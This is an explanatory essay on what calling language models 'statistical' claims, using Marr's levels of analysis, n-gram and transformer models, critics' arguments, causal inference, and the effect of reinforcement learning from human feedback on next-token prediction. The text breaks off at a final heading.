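# What "statistical" says, and does not say, about how language models work

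## What does a language model do, and what are Marr's three levels?

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of a text, given the text so far. Claude Shannon formalised text prediction around 1950, and speech researchers at IBM built working models based on the idea from the 1970s. Today's large language models are neural networks trained on trillions of words, and they power assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Because these systems use such probabilities to produce everything they write, critics often call them "mere statistics" or "just next-token predictors". Some critics think the label settles how the systems work inside, or what they could never do. Others accept the label but think little follows from it.

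Who is right depends partly on what kind of description "statistical" is. An information-processing system has several correct descriptions at once, and people usually sort them using three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982). The first level describes what problem the system solves and why that is the right problem, the second describes which representations and steps it uses, and the third describes how a physical device carries out those steps. The levels are easiest to understand with a language model whose workings are fully visible, and such models exist.

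### A model made of counts

An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of what followed the last few words. The simplest useful version, the bigram model, looks at one previous word only. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their standard textbook, build one from three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". They add a marker at the beginning and end of each sentence, so that the model also covers how sentences start and stop. Training then consists of counting. The word "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so the probability of "am" after "I" is 2/3. In general, writing C for the number of times a word or pair occurs:

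P(word | previous word) = C(previous word, word) / C(previous word)

The probability of a sentence is, by the chain rule, the product of each word's probability given all the words before it. The bigram model approximates this by using only the previous word. For "I am Sam", it multiplies the probabilities of the opening "I", then "am", then "Sam", then the end of the sentence, which gives 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/9. "I am" is not a complete sentence in the training text, but its probability is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/9, twice that of "I am Sam", which is. Even this tiny model can therefore produce a new sentence, but it gives probability zero to any sentence containing a word pair that never occurs in the three training sentences.

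With more text, the counts begin to reflect grammar and people's tastes. Jurafsky and Martin also use 9,332 queries to an old restaurant-information system in Berkeley. In these queries, "want" follows "i" 827 times out of 2,533, a probability of 0.33. A verb usually follows "to" because of English grammar, and "chinese" follows "want" about six times as often as "english" does because of what people in Berkeley liked to eat. The model consists of a table of counts and a rule for dividing them, with no separate component for grammar or cuisine.

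For an n-gram model, the statistical description is also the mechanism. Someone who has the table and the division rule knows everything that happens between input and output. Many people probably imagine that a chatbot works this way when they call it statistical.

The method works poorly for longer histories. The restaurant queries contain 1,446 different words, so a table with a row for every possible four-word history would need more than four trillion rows, almost all of them empty. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the whole web is too small to give good estimates for entire sentences, because people keep inventing new ones. Newer software can look up sequences of any length in a corpus of five trillion tokens, but a history that nobody has written before still has a count of zero.

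### From counts to a network

Large language models perform the same task without the table. They work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers breaks into 27 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, called the context, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities form the conditional distribution over the next token, written p(w | context). In the textbook's illustration, the context "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33.

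A program turns the model's distributions into text one token at a time. It picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the context, and runs the model again. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

The network inside this loop is usually a transformer. It first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. Each position in the text then has its own column of layers (Jurafsky and Martin, *Large Language Models*, 2026), and each layer consists of several smaller networks. One of these, called attention, brings in information from earlier positions, and another transforms the combined result. After the last layer, the network converts the numbers at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. What the network computes depends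 on its parameters, which are mostly weights, the numbers by which it multiplies the values passing through. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. None of them is a count of how often one word followed another, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them one by one.

Training sets the weights. It needs a measure of how bad a prediction was, and the standard measure is the cross-entropy loss. For a single prediction, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token had probability 0.44, the loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.82; if it had probability 0.08, the loss is 2.53. Over a text of N tokens one takes the average:

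loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token t | tokens 1 to t−1)

By the chain rule, the sum of these logarithms is the logarithm of the probability of the whole text, so lowering the loss is the same as making the training text more probable. Among all possible bigram models, the one that uses the relative frequencies from the table makes its training text most probable. A count table and a transformer can therefore both be solutions to the same problem. A one-line formula gives the solution for the bigram model, but nobody has such a formula for the transformer, so engineers search for good weights by gradient descent. The training program works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats.

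Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The training program feeds the network billions or trillions of tokens of text, compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the weights. The network has to complete sentences such as "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", so it must learn a lot besides word order to predict well. The result, called a base model, continues text but often fails to follow instructions. In an early example from Jurafsky and Martin, a user asked a model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model answered with a similar request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. This is a plausible continuation of the prompt, since one exercise often follows another on a page.

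Post-training follows pretraining. In instruction tuning, the network trains on instructions paired with good responses, still by predicting tokens, but only those of the response. In preference alignment, it trains on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable and the rejected one less so. In a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the network generates answers to problems in, for instance, mathematics or logic, and a program rewards the correct ones. The loop that produces text stays the same throughout, and Jurafsky and Martin conclude that answering questions and following instructions is "all just predicting tokens", though whether the phrase still means the same thing after training by reward is a separate question.

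### The cash register

Marr explained his levels using a supermarket cash register. The first, the computational level, describes what the device does and why. A cash register does addition, which maps pairs of numbers to single numbers. Addition has the same properties however the numbers are written. Their order and grouping don't affect the sum, adding zero changes nothing, and every number has a negative that cancels it.

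The other half of the computational level is why the register adds prices instead of, say, multiplying them. Marr found the answer in what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. Someone who buys an item and returns it for a refund should have spent nothing. These expectations correspond to properties of addition, and Marr held that they define it. A full definition requires one more expectation, because "exclusive or", an operation on binary numbers, obeys all four rules but would give two items with the same price a total of zero. The reason for the computation still lies in the practice of shopping, outside the machine.

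The second level, representation and algorithm, describes how the device gets its answer. The number thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten and hard to see whether it is a power of two. Binary does the opposite, and Roman numerals make multiplication hard. Given Arabic numerals, the register might add the rightmost digits first and carry, as children learn to do. Other procedures give the same totals but may differ in speed, tolerance of small errors, or whether they work on all the digits at once. A register could even look up each total in a huge printed table of sums, and a customer could not tell from the receipts whether it did this or carried digits.

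The third level is implementation, which is how the algorithm is physically carried out. A child using a pencil may follow the same algorithm as a cash register using transistors. Marr mentions a computer built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that ran the standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, and an explanation can fail because it is at the wrong level. Marr explains the afterimage that follows staring at a light bulb mainly by the physical mechanism of the eye. He also discusses the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Some circuit in the brain with two stable states must be involved, but few people would accept an explanation that left out the fact that the drawing fits two different solid objects.

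Marr's computational level covers why a system computes a function as well as which function it computes, but readers often drop the "why" and treat the level as only a statement of inputs and outputs. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue against this reading with the example of a brain circuit that helps to control eye movements. The circuit receives signals for the eye's velocity and produces signals for its position, so mathematically it performs integration. Explaining why it integrates and does not, for instance, factorise requires looking at the eye itself, whose change in position is the integral of its velocity over time. The computation is right for the task because it has the same mathematical structure as the eye's movement.

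A computational-level description of a language model must also explain what the model computes and why. "It predicts the next token" covers only the what. Part of the why is practical, since text is plentiful and itself provides the correct answer for each prediction. The other part is that people mostly write about things, so which words are likely next depends on those things as well as on the preceding words. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) argues that accurate prediction requires implicit inferences about the events that the text describes. How far any given network makes such inferences is an empirical question, but a computational-level description that mentions only the words is still incomplete.

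### Levels are not sizes

Marr's three levels are levels of analysis, meaning different questions about one system. Bechtel and Shagrir warn against confusing them with levels of organisation, which run from a whole system down to its smallest parts. A transformer, for example, has layers, attention components within layers, and single artificial neurons. One can ask of any of these parts what it computes and why, by what steps, and in what material.

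A language model does multiply matrices, but knowing this doesn't tell us how billions of these small operations fit together. Similarly, knowing how single transistors work doesn't tell us whether a cash register carries digits or looks up sums. The common argument that a language model is "only" multiplying matrices, and therefore cannot be doing anything more interesting, overlooks this distinction.

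*Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a blog post by a philosopher, calls Marr's distinction "a mess". Brains consist of systems made of areas, which are made of networks, which are made of neurons, and computers have a similar nesting from processors down to logic gates. One can ask what a component does and how it is implemented at each stage, so the post argues that there is no clean line between algorithm and implementation, only descriptions of a process in more or less detail. This is a strong objection to the view that nature has exactly three layers. It is a weaker objection to using the levels to keep questions separate, and it is a useful reminder to say which component one is talking about.

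### The learning process and the trained network

For language models, we also have to choose which of two systems to ask the three questions about, because the answers differ. One is the learning process, which takes in text and produces weights, and the other is the trained network, which takes in a context and produces a distribution.

Much of the older work on machine learning applied Marr's levels to how a network is designed and trained. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) apply them to a system that learned to play Atari games. They place its goal of maximising reward at the computational level, its learning rule at the algorithmic level, and the network's architecture at the implementation level. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, reply that such an analysis is useful to designers but doesn't address what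 the network learned to represent or which procedure it learned to follow. They add that applying the levels to the trained network gives only trivial answers until someone interprets its internals. For example, one could answer that the representations are lists of numbers and the algorithm is to run the network from its first layer to its last, but that is true of every network.

For a language model after pretraining, the two analyses look roughly like this:

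| Level | The learning process | The trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Find weights that make the training text probable, because doing so builds up widely useful knowledge | Map a context to a distribution over next tokens; the reason this mapping is the right one depends on the text and what it describes |
| Algorithmic | Predict, compare with the real next token, adjust the weights by gradient descent | Whatever representations and steps the weights encode, which researchers have to discover |
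| Implementation | Training software and the chips it runs on | The weights and units, and the chips that run them |

The training objective belongs primarily in the left-hand column, because the training program minimises cross-entropy. When a trained model answers a question, nothing computes a loss, there is no correct next token to compare against, and the weights stay fixed. The network computes the function that training found. One can still call that function next-token prediction, and for a base model the description is apt, but this is a separate claim about the trained network and needs its own support. Hamrick and Mohamed note that Tomaso Poggio, who developed the levels with Marr, proposed adding learning as a level of its own, which would be another way to distinguish training from the trained network.

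### Where does next-token prediction belong?

Ku and colleagues put next-token prediction at the computational level. They consider it a sensible place to start because people wrote the objective down explicitly, which makes it the best-understood thing about these systems. They compare it to evolutionary pressures, and argue that the training objective can help to explain the behaviour of models as aerodynamics helps to explain the flight of birds. For instance, they use it to predict that models will do better when the correct answer is itself a probable piece of text. The comparison is a good one, and it also shows that the objective leaves much about the models open, since, as they point out, different species flap and soar differently under the same aerodynamics.

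The loop that emits one token after another seems to be an algorithm in Marr's sense rather than an implementation, because the procedure would be the same on any chip. It is a very partial algorithm, since the network produces each distribution. In informal discussion, people sometimes call next-token prediction mere implementation, meaning that it is only how a system that really translates or writes programs delivers its output. This view has some plausibility if "next-token prediction" refers to the loop.

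Researchers also disagree about where the borders between the levels lie. In trained networks, they have found circuits, groups of connected units that carry out identifiable operations. Ku and colleagues list the study of circuits under implementation, while Davies and Khakzar treat it as the study of algorithms. Hamrick and Mohamed place one type of network at two levels within a single paper. They class it as implementation when they analyse the whole game-playing system, and as an algorithm when they analyse the system's visual component by itself. They do not consider this a mistake, and they welcome disagreement over their classifications because it exposes assumptions. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, concludes that for language models the scheme is a "leaky abstraction", meaning that it is useful but its levels are not fully separate, and that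 researchers usually have to argue for where they draw a border.

Next-token prediction seems to be a computational-level description, both of the learning process and of a base model. As an objective, it is the problem that pretraining solves. As a description of a base model, it specifies what kind of output the network computes from what kind of input. Neither description specifies the steps by which the network gets from input to output.

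## What different claims does the word "statistical" make?

Someone who calls a language model "statistical" may be making any of at least five claims. The output claim is that the model produces probabilities. The training claim is that engineers fitted it to data by reducing its prediction error. The function claim is that its outputs match the distribution of its training text. The mechanism claim is that it works by storing and combining surface statistics, meaning how often particular words or tokens occur near one another. The evidence claim is that it could not have learned certain things from its training data, such as what causes what.

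People rarely specify which claim they mean, and one sentence can express all five. The table uses "it only predicts likely words" as the example.

| Reading | What the sentence then means | Marr's level | What follows about the trained network's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The model returns a probability for each possible next token | Computational: the form of the answer | Almost nothing; its last step must produce probabilities |
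| Training | Training adjusted the weights to make text more predictable | Computational and algorithmic, but for the learning process | It predicts well enough to have survived training |
| Function | The model's probabilities match the ways in which people's texts continue | Computational, for the trained network | It is one of the many procedures that compute this function |
| Mechanism | The model combines stored records of which words go together | Algorithmic | The claim is itself a description of the algorithm |
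| Evidence | Text can teach which words are likely but not, for instance, why things happen | Computational, for the learning process | It cannot use information that the data lacked, but its steps remain open |

The output reading is the easiest to check, because you only have to look at the network's last step, but it is also the least informative. A programmer could wrap an ordinary calculator so that, after "12 + 30 =", it gave "42" a probability of 1 and everything else a probability of 0. The computer scientist Peter Norvig makes the general point in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011, later revised) that any deterministic model is also a probabilistic model whose probabilities are all 0 or 1.

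"Statistical" can also refer to the random draw that often picks the next token. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025), a Spanish paper on whether language models understand, presents the sceptical view that a model chooses a word by "mera estadística" ("mere statistics"), at random from a distribution, and not by its meaning. But the draw happens after the network has computed the distribution, so we can't infer from the randomness whether anything like meaning played a part in computing it.

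If "statistical" means trained on data, language models are plainly statistical, but so is much else. Norvig defines a statistical model as a mathematical model that is modified or trained using data points. By this definition, Newton's law of gravitation is statistical, because physicists estimate the gravitational constant from experiments with random errors. Yet the law gives an exact force for any two masses at a given distance, and few people would call it mere statistics.

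On the function reading, "statistical" means that a model's probabilities match how likely people would be to continue a text in each possible way. This is an idealised distribution, and the corpus is a sample from it. Frequencies in the corpus can't be the target, because a long passage usually occurs there once or not at all. Researchers test the match by measuring the model's loss on text it was not trained on.

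Even a perfect match would not show which algorithm produced it, just as a cash register's receipts do not show how it adds. Norvig's example is the nine justices of the US Supreme Court, who all shake hands with one another when they meet. One can calculate the number of handshakes among n justices as n × (n − 1) / 2. One can also rank the justices by seniority and add up the handshakes each has with more junior colleagues, or look up the answer in a table for zero to nine justices, which ends with 36. All three methods give the same answers for any possible attendance, but if Congress added a tenth justice, the two calculations would give 45 and the table would have no entry.

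The mechanism reading is the only one of the five that describes the trained network's algorithm. It is true of an n-gram model, and it would be true of a transformer if its internal steps amounted to looking up and combining records of surface statistics. Finding out whether they do requires examining those steps, or testing the network on inputs where surface statistics would give the wrong answer.

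The evidence reading is true if two situations that differ in the relevant way would have produced the same training text. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) gives an example of a two-sentence training set in which "won" and "lost" follow exactly the same words. A learner with no other information would conclude that the two words mean nearly the same thing. The essay concedes that a huge collection of text may reveal more relations between words, but maintains that models would still follow a distributional pattern. The two-sentence example is about the data, so it doesn't support this claim about the models. More text also weakens the example, since people write different things after a team has won than after it has lost.

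In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly makes a similar complaint about another popular label, "pattern matching". He thinks it describes a language model's task reasonably well but barely describes the model's algorithm.

### Why the word suggests counting

In language technology, "statistical" long referred to a particular mechanism. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, recounts that statistical language models dominated the field from the 1990s. These were n-gram models, which stored counts for sequences of up to five words. Some researchers still use the word this way. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) reserves "purely statistical models" for n-gram models, in contrast to the neural networks that replaced them. Statisticians use the word far more broadly, for almost anything fitted to data. Someone told that a transformer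 is statistical in this broad sense can easily picture a larger n-gram model.

The linguist Noam Chomsky was thinking of counting models when he made the best-known objections to probabilistic accounts of language, which Norvig quotes and answers. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky concluded that probabilistic models give "no particular insight" into some of the basic problems of syntax. One of his reasons was that words far apart in a sentence may have to agree. English speakers accept "She never, ever, ever fiddles around with electrical equipment" and reject the same sentence with "fiddle", however often "ever" is repeated. After four "evers" in a row, a model that uses only the last four words has the same input whether the sentence began with "I" or "She", so it must give "fiddle" the same probability in both cases. A model that uses more words has the same problem when "ever"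 is repeated more times.

Another argument, from Chomsky, used the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". He held that neither this sentence nor its reversal, "furiously sleep ideas green colorless", had ever occurred in an English speaker's experience, yet only the first is grammatical. If probability is past frequency, both have probability zero. In 1969 he went further and called the notion of the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless one". Norvig takes Chomsky's main argument to be that every new sentence would have probability zero on any interpretation of probability Chomsky knew, although people produce new sentences all the time.

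The objection about zeros is the weaker one. Engineers use smoothing, which reserves some probability for sequences that never occurred in training. Norvig reports that in 2001 Fernando Pereira trained a model with word categories on newspaper text and found "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times more probable than the same words in reverse order. Norvig repeated the test with a much cruder model without categories, trained on books from 1800 to 1954 so that the data could not include Chomsky's sentence, and still found a ratio of about 10,000. This result shows that Chomsky's example fails even against smoothed counts, but not that a probabilistic model can have a grammar inside it.

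Norvig agrees that Chomsky was right about Markov chains of words, in which the next word depends on a fixed number of previous words, but denies that the same is true of probabilistic models in general. A probabilistic context-free grammar has rules for building sentences as trees, and each rule has a probability. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of the rules used to build it. Suppose one rule pairs a subject like "she" with a verb phrase like "never fiddles", another pairs "I" with "never fiddle", and a third adds one more "ever" with probability 0.1. Each extra "ever" then makes the sentence ten times less probable, but "She never, ever fiddle" has probability zero however many times "ever" is repeated, because no combination of rules produces it.

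Such a grammar outputs probabilities, which a program can fit to data. The output and training readings are therefore true of the grammar, but the mechanism reading is false because the grammar works by building trees. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, likewise hold that a model can output string probabilities and still be hierarchical, and that whether a given neural network is like this is an empirical question.

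Chomsky later made a different complaint, at a symposium at MIT in 2011, that work on statistical models "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". He objected to settling for the function reading, because a model might match the data closely and still explain nothing about why languages have the grammars they do. Norvig fairly replies that describing facts accurately has always been a large part of science. But even a model that contains trees would answer Chomsky's objection only if researchers could learn something from the trees.

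### Which claim do the critics make?

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper mainly about the risks of ever larger models. The paper defines language models by their training task, predicting strings, and so groups n-gram models with transformers such as GPT-3. It says these systems differ in the size of their training data and in the range of things they can affect.

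The sentence that introduces the term "stochastic parrot" makes a stronger claim. It describes a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on the probabilities with which they combine and without reference to meaning. Taken literally, this is the mechanism reading. It fits an n-gram model very well, but the definition by training doesn't establish that a transformer works this way.

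Bender and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding, to show that models had been exploiting the cues. This is evidence about how the models of that period solved those tests, though it doesn't automatically extend to other tasks or later models. Bender and colleagues further argue that training text is "only form" and never included sharing thoughts with a listener, so a model's output can't rest on communicative intent or a model of the world. This argument moves from the evidence reading to a conclusion about what happens inside the network. If it works, it shows that the network's processing lacks something, but not that the network stitches remembered sequences together. Whether form alone can yield meaning has long been disputed.

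In an interview with Tech Brew (2021), Bender presented the metaphor largely as a warning to readers, who see fluent English and supply the meaning themselves. This warning could be sound whatever algorithm the models turned out to use.

People often use "stochastic parrot" and "next-word predictor" interchangeably, but Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) point out in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that they are different claims. Parrots mimic sounds without predicting words, and a mechanism that predicts words might in principle use their meanings to do it.

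Shanahan (2022) states the function reading most clearly in *Talking About Large Language Models*, which describes these systems as "generative mathematical models of the statistical distribution of tokens" in the vast public corpus of human text. In his view, someone who gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are most likely to come next given that distribution. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to this question, just as "little star" is for "Twinkle twinkle".

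Shanahan doesn't conclude from this that models work by counting. He says that they don't work by cutting and pasting fragments of their training text, and could not solve unfamiliar reasoning problems if they did. One of his examples is a prompt that turns "brink, brank" into "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" into "spluffy", then ends with "crick, crack". The likely continuation is "cruck". Few people can have written that sequence, so "likely" must refer to the idealised distribution, not to a count. He thinks that a large enough model could plausibly acquire a fairly general mechanism for completing patterns.

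His argument does go further when he discusses belief. He writes that a model's internal mechanisms, "whatever they are", cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether its words are true, because the model has no access to an external reality against which to check them. The function reading alone would not establish this, since true statements might be more likely than false ones for reasons that a good predictor has to track. His conclusion also needs the premise about access. That premise resembles the evidence reading, but it covers what a system can consult while it is running as well as what it learned in training.

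The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus more often makes the mechanism claim. In a 2021 Carnegie Council interview, *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, he described learning from raw data as "just looking at correlations" and said that GPT-3 was good at tracking relationships between words. He contrasted this with knowing what entities exist in the world and what they can and can't do. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* quotes a 2023 paper of his in which models seem capable of "some automatic computations pertaining to distributional statistics" but lack "generative world models". This claim is about the algorithmic level because it roughly describes which computations a model performs and which representations it lacks.

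In *A Sentence is Worth a Thousand Pictures*, Leivada, Marcus and colleagues (2023) also tested a claim of this kind, the hypothesis that models "solely rely on fixed associations" between words and their embeddings. They asked people and models to decode sentences in which numbers replaced some of the letters, as in "l4ngu4ge". People did very well and the models struggled, and the researchers concluded that this confirmed the hypothesis. The result supports it, but the way models receive text could also explain the result. A language model receives tokens, not the shapes of letters. Replacing an "a" with a "4" can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, even though the two characters look alike to people. A model with rich knowledge of the world could fail the task for this reason.

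A single failure can also fit several readings. In *Statistics versus Understanding*, Marcus describes a story that he and Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 to continue. Someone pours a glass of cranberry juice, absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice, and tries to sniff it but has a bad cold. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drank it and died. Marcus took this to show a complete failure to understand human biology, and he may be right. But stories that dwell on a suspicious drink and a blocked nose often end in poisoning, so GPT-3's continuation might also be a reasonable prediction of how the text would continue.

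### What can text teach about causes?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has given the evidence reading its most exact form. In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, he sorts questions into three rungs of a "ladder of causation":

- **Association** concerns what one observation tells us about another. P(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases where x happened.
- **Intervention** concerns what would happen if someone acted. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone made x happen.
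- **Counterfactuals** concern what would have happened in a particular case if something about it had been different.

Data from one rung may not answer questions on the next. Suppose a log records whether a light and a fan in a corridor are on. On half of the days both are on, and on the other half both are off. The light's switch may also power the fan, or the fan's switch may also power the light. The log would be the same either way, and P(fan on | light on) would be 1. But if somebody turns on the light by hand, the fan is certain to run under the first wiring, so P(fan on | do(light on)) is 1. Under the second, the fan runs only on the half of days when it would have been running anyway, so the probability is 1/2.

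Similarly, experiments can't always show what would have happened to a particular person under a different treatment. Suppose half of the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may cure the half who would otherwise have stayed ill and keep the other half ill. The trial's figures would be the same either way, but a patient who took the drug and stayed ill would have recovered without it only in the second case.

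Elias Bareinboim and three colleagues proved the general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022). For almost every causal model, associations leave some questions about interventions undetermined, and interventions leave some counterfactuals undetermined. "Almost every" here means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero. Analysts can still draw causal conclusions from observational data if they add assumptions about what affects what, but the data alone don't supply those assumptions.

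Pearl expressed this concern when he told *Quanta Magazine* in 2018 that the impressive achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting". This is a fair description of training, since gradient descent fits a function to data. It is a criticism only if we also assume that the data record only associations, and not interventions or counterfactuals.

The premise often holds for images and sensor readings. Shanahan gives the example of a model trained on captioned pictures, which might produce the word "dog" when shown a kennel because dogs and kennels tend to appear together. The premise is much more doubtful for text, because people write down what happened when they did things. Medical journals contain the results of randomised trials, repair manuals describe what each switch does, and historians argue about what would have happened if a war had gone differently. In the corridor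 example, a reader can't tell the two wirings apart from the log, but can from an electrician's note that "the light switch also starts the fan". A language model trained on the note fits associations among its words, as with any text, but the words record the result of an intervention that somebody else made.

This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to text too but concerns different variables. Someone who has only a corpus can't in general work out what people would have written if, say, a censor had intervened, but the corpus may still contain information about light switches.

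The reply also has limits. Zečević and colleagues accept in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that text contains causal facts, but suspect that models which answer causal questions correctly are often reciting those facts. If so, a model could know from its training text that smoking causes cancer but be unable to work out the effects of something nobody has studied. Whether a given model can do more is a question about its mechanism, which the evidence reading alone can't answer. Text also contains many false causal claims, so a learner needs some way to tell which claims to trust.

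*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) discusses a related argument by Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who distinguish computation, which relates inputs to outputs, from causal reasoning. Felin and Holweg argue that people interpret what they observe with theories about causes, whereas models have no experience of the world from which to form causal expectations. Kempt and Lavie reply that models able to correct their own intermediate steps may have more substantial capacities than this argument suggests. The causal hierarchy theorem supports Felin and Holweg on one point, since observations yield causal answers only when combined with assumptions. But people acquire many of their causal theories by reading or being told, and those theories are in the training text too. Some models also get more direct evidence during post-training, when they write a program, run it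 and receive a reward that depends on the result. Their own outputs then produce some of the data they learn from.

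## Is a model still a next-token predictor after reinforcement learning?

The Canadian blogger Stephen Downes reports an example from an article by Garrin McGoldrick, which compares two chess programs. The first has learned from grandmasters' games to name the move a grandmaster would most likely play next. The second has also learned from games it generated itself, and it picks the move most likely to win. Both take a position and return a move, but only the first predicts what a player would do. McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second program a next-move predictor. Downes agrees and adds that current language models are like the second program.

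If they are right, "next-token predictor" is wrong about today's assistants even as a description of their task, before anyone asks about their algorithm.

### From likely text to rewarded text

Instruction tuning still trains the model to predict text, so the function reading can apply, but with a different corpus. The model's probabilities now match how the writers of the example responses would answer, rather than how web pages continue.

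Reinforcement learning has no reference text, so no position in a response has a correct next token. The network writes a whole response, a program scores it, and training makes similar responses more or less probable depending on the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. When the check covers only the final answer, a solution unlike anything in the corpus gets the full score if that answer is right.

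After reinforcement learning, the network still computes a probability for each possible next token, so the output reading still holds, but the function reading does not. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with versions that had gone through RLHF. The RLHF versions were consistently worse at predicting web pages, scientific papers and recent news stories, and even conversations with assistants, which they were trained to produce. Further training on the test collections didn't close the gap. These models are old, but newer ones are also trained for reward, and a reward for correct answers would do nothing to preserve a model's ability to predict news stories.

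### The reweighting formula

Training for reward alone has an awkward ideal solution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best possible model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. RLHF therefore usually includes a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with. If p₀(x) is the starting model's probability for a whole response x, p(x) is the new model's, and r(x) is the reward, training tries to maximise

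average reward − β × KL(p, p₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)) over responses drawn from the new model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. The number β sets the price of moving away. The distribution that maximises the whole expression is

p(x) = p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly with probability 0.1, correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and β is 0.25. Correct answers together then have the weight 0.1 × e⁴, or about 5.46, and wrong answers together keep the weight 0.9. The new probability of a correct answer is 5.46 / (5.46 + 0.9), or about 0.86. It would be only 0.23 if β were 1, and above 0.999 if β were 0.1. For any β, the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers stays the same, and an answer with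 probability zero stays at zero.

The formula applies to whole responses, but it also determines the probability of each token. A token's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's continuations from that token. Suppose the model in the example begins half of its answers with "Let" and half with "The", and that 18% of the first kind are correct but only 2% of the second. After ideal training, the probability of "Let" rises from 0.5 to about 0.84. The corpus hasn't changed, but "Let" has become more probable because the starting model's answers were more often correct when they began with it.

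Korbak and colleagues read the formula as having the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the evidence. On this view, which defenders of the label might welcome, a tuned model is still a kind of predictor, one that has updated on the assumption that its text scores well. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also discusses RLHF as a method of conditioning a predictor.

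The mathematics is sound, but the "evidence" is a score that engineers chose, not something observed in the world. Actual training can also depart from the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early. Some developers omit the penalty when they train on checkable answers. The starting model is then only where the search begins, and the Bayesian reading no longer describes the objective.

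### What is the result a distribution of?

A base model's probabilities are trained to match how people would continue a text. Reward training has no such target. The 0.86 in the worked example therefore isn't an estimate of how often people follow that question with the right answer in any real body of text.

A tuned model predicts its own output in the trivial sense that any device that draws from a distribution matches its own draws perfectly. But tuned models also write text that is unusually easy to predict. Li and colleagues found that RLHF models gave their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9 when continuing their own text, against well below 0.7 for base models. They also drew 100 responses to each of 80 prompts and found that, on average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60 of the 100. The text between these shared sequences varied. Li and colleagues suggest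 that anything that acts over a long stretch has to make its own future predictable, whereas a good predictor of other people's text has to preserve their variety.

A tuned model can be described as predicting which text would earn reward, but "chooses" fits its objective better than "predicts", even if it may sound too grand for a network. A prediction is wrong when it doesn't match what happens, but a response that scores zero had no event to match.

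### Calibration before and after

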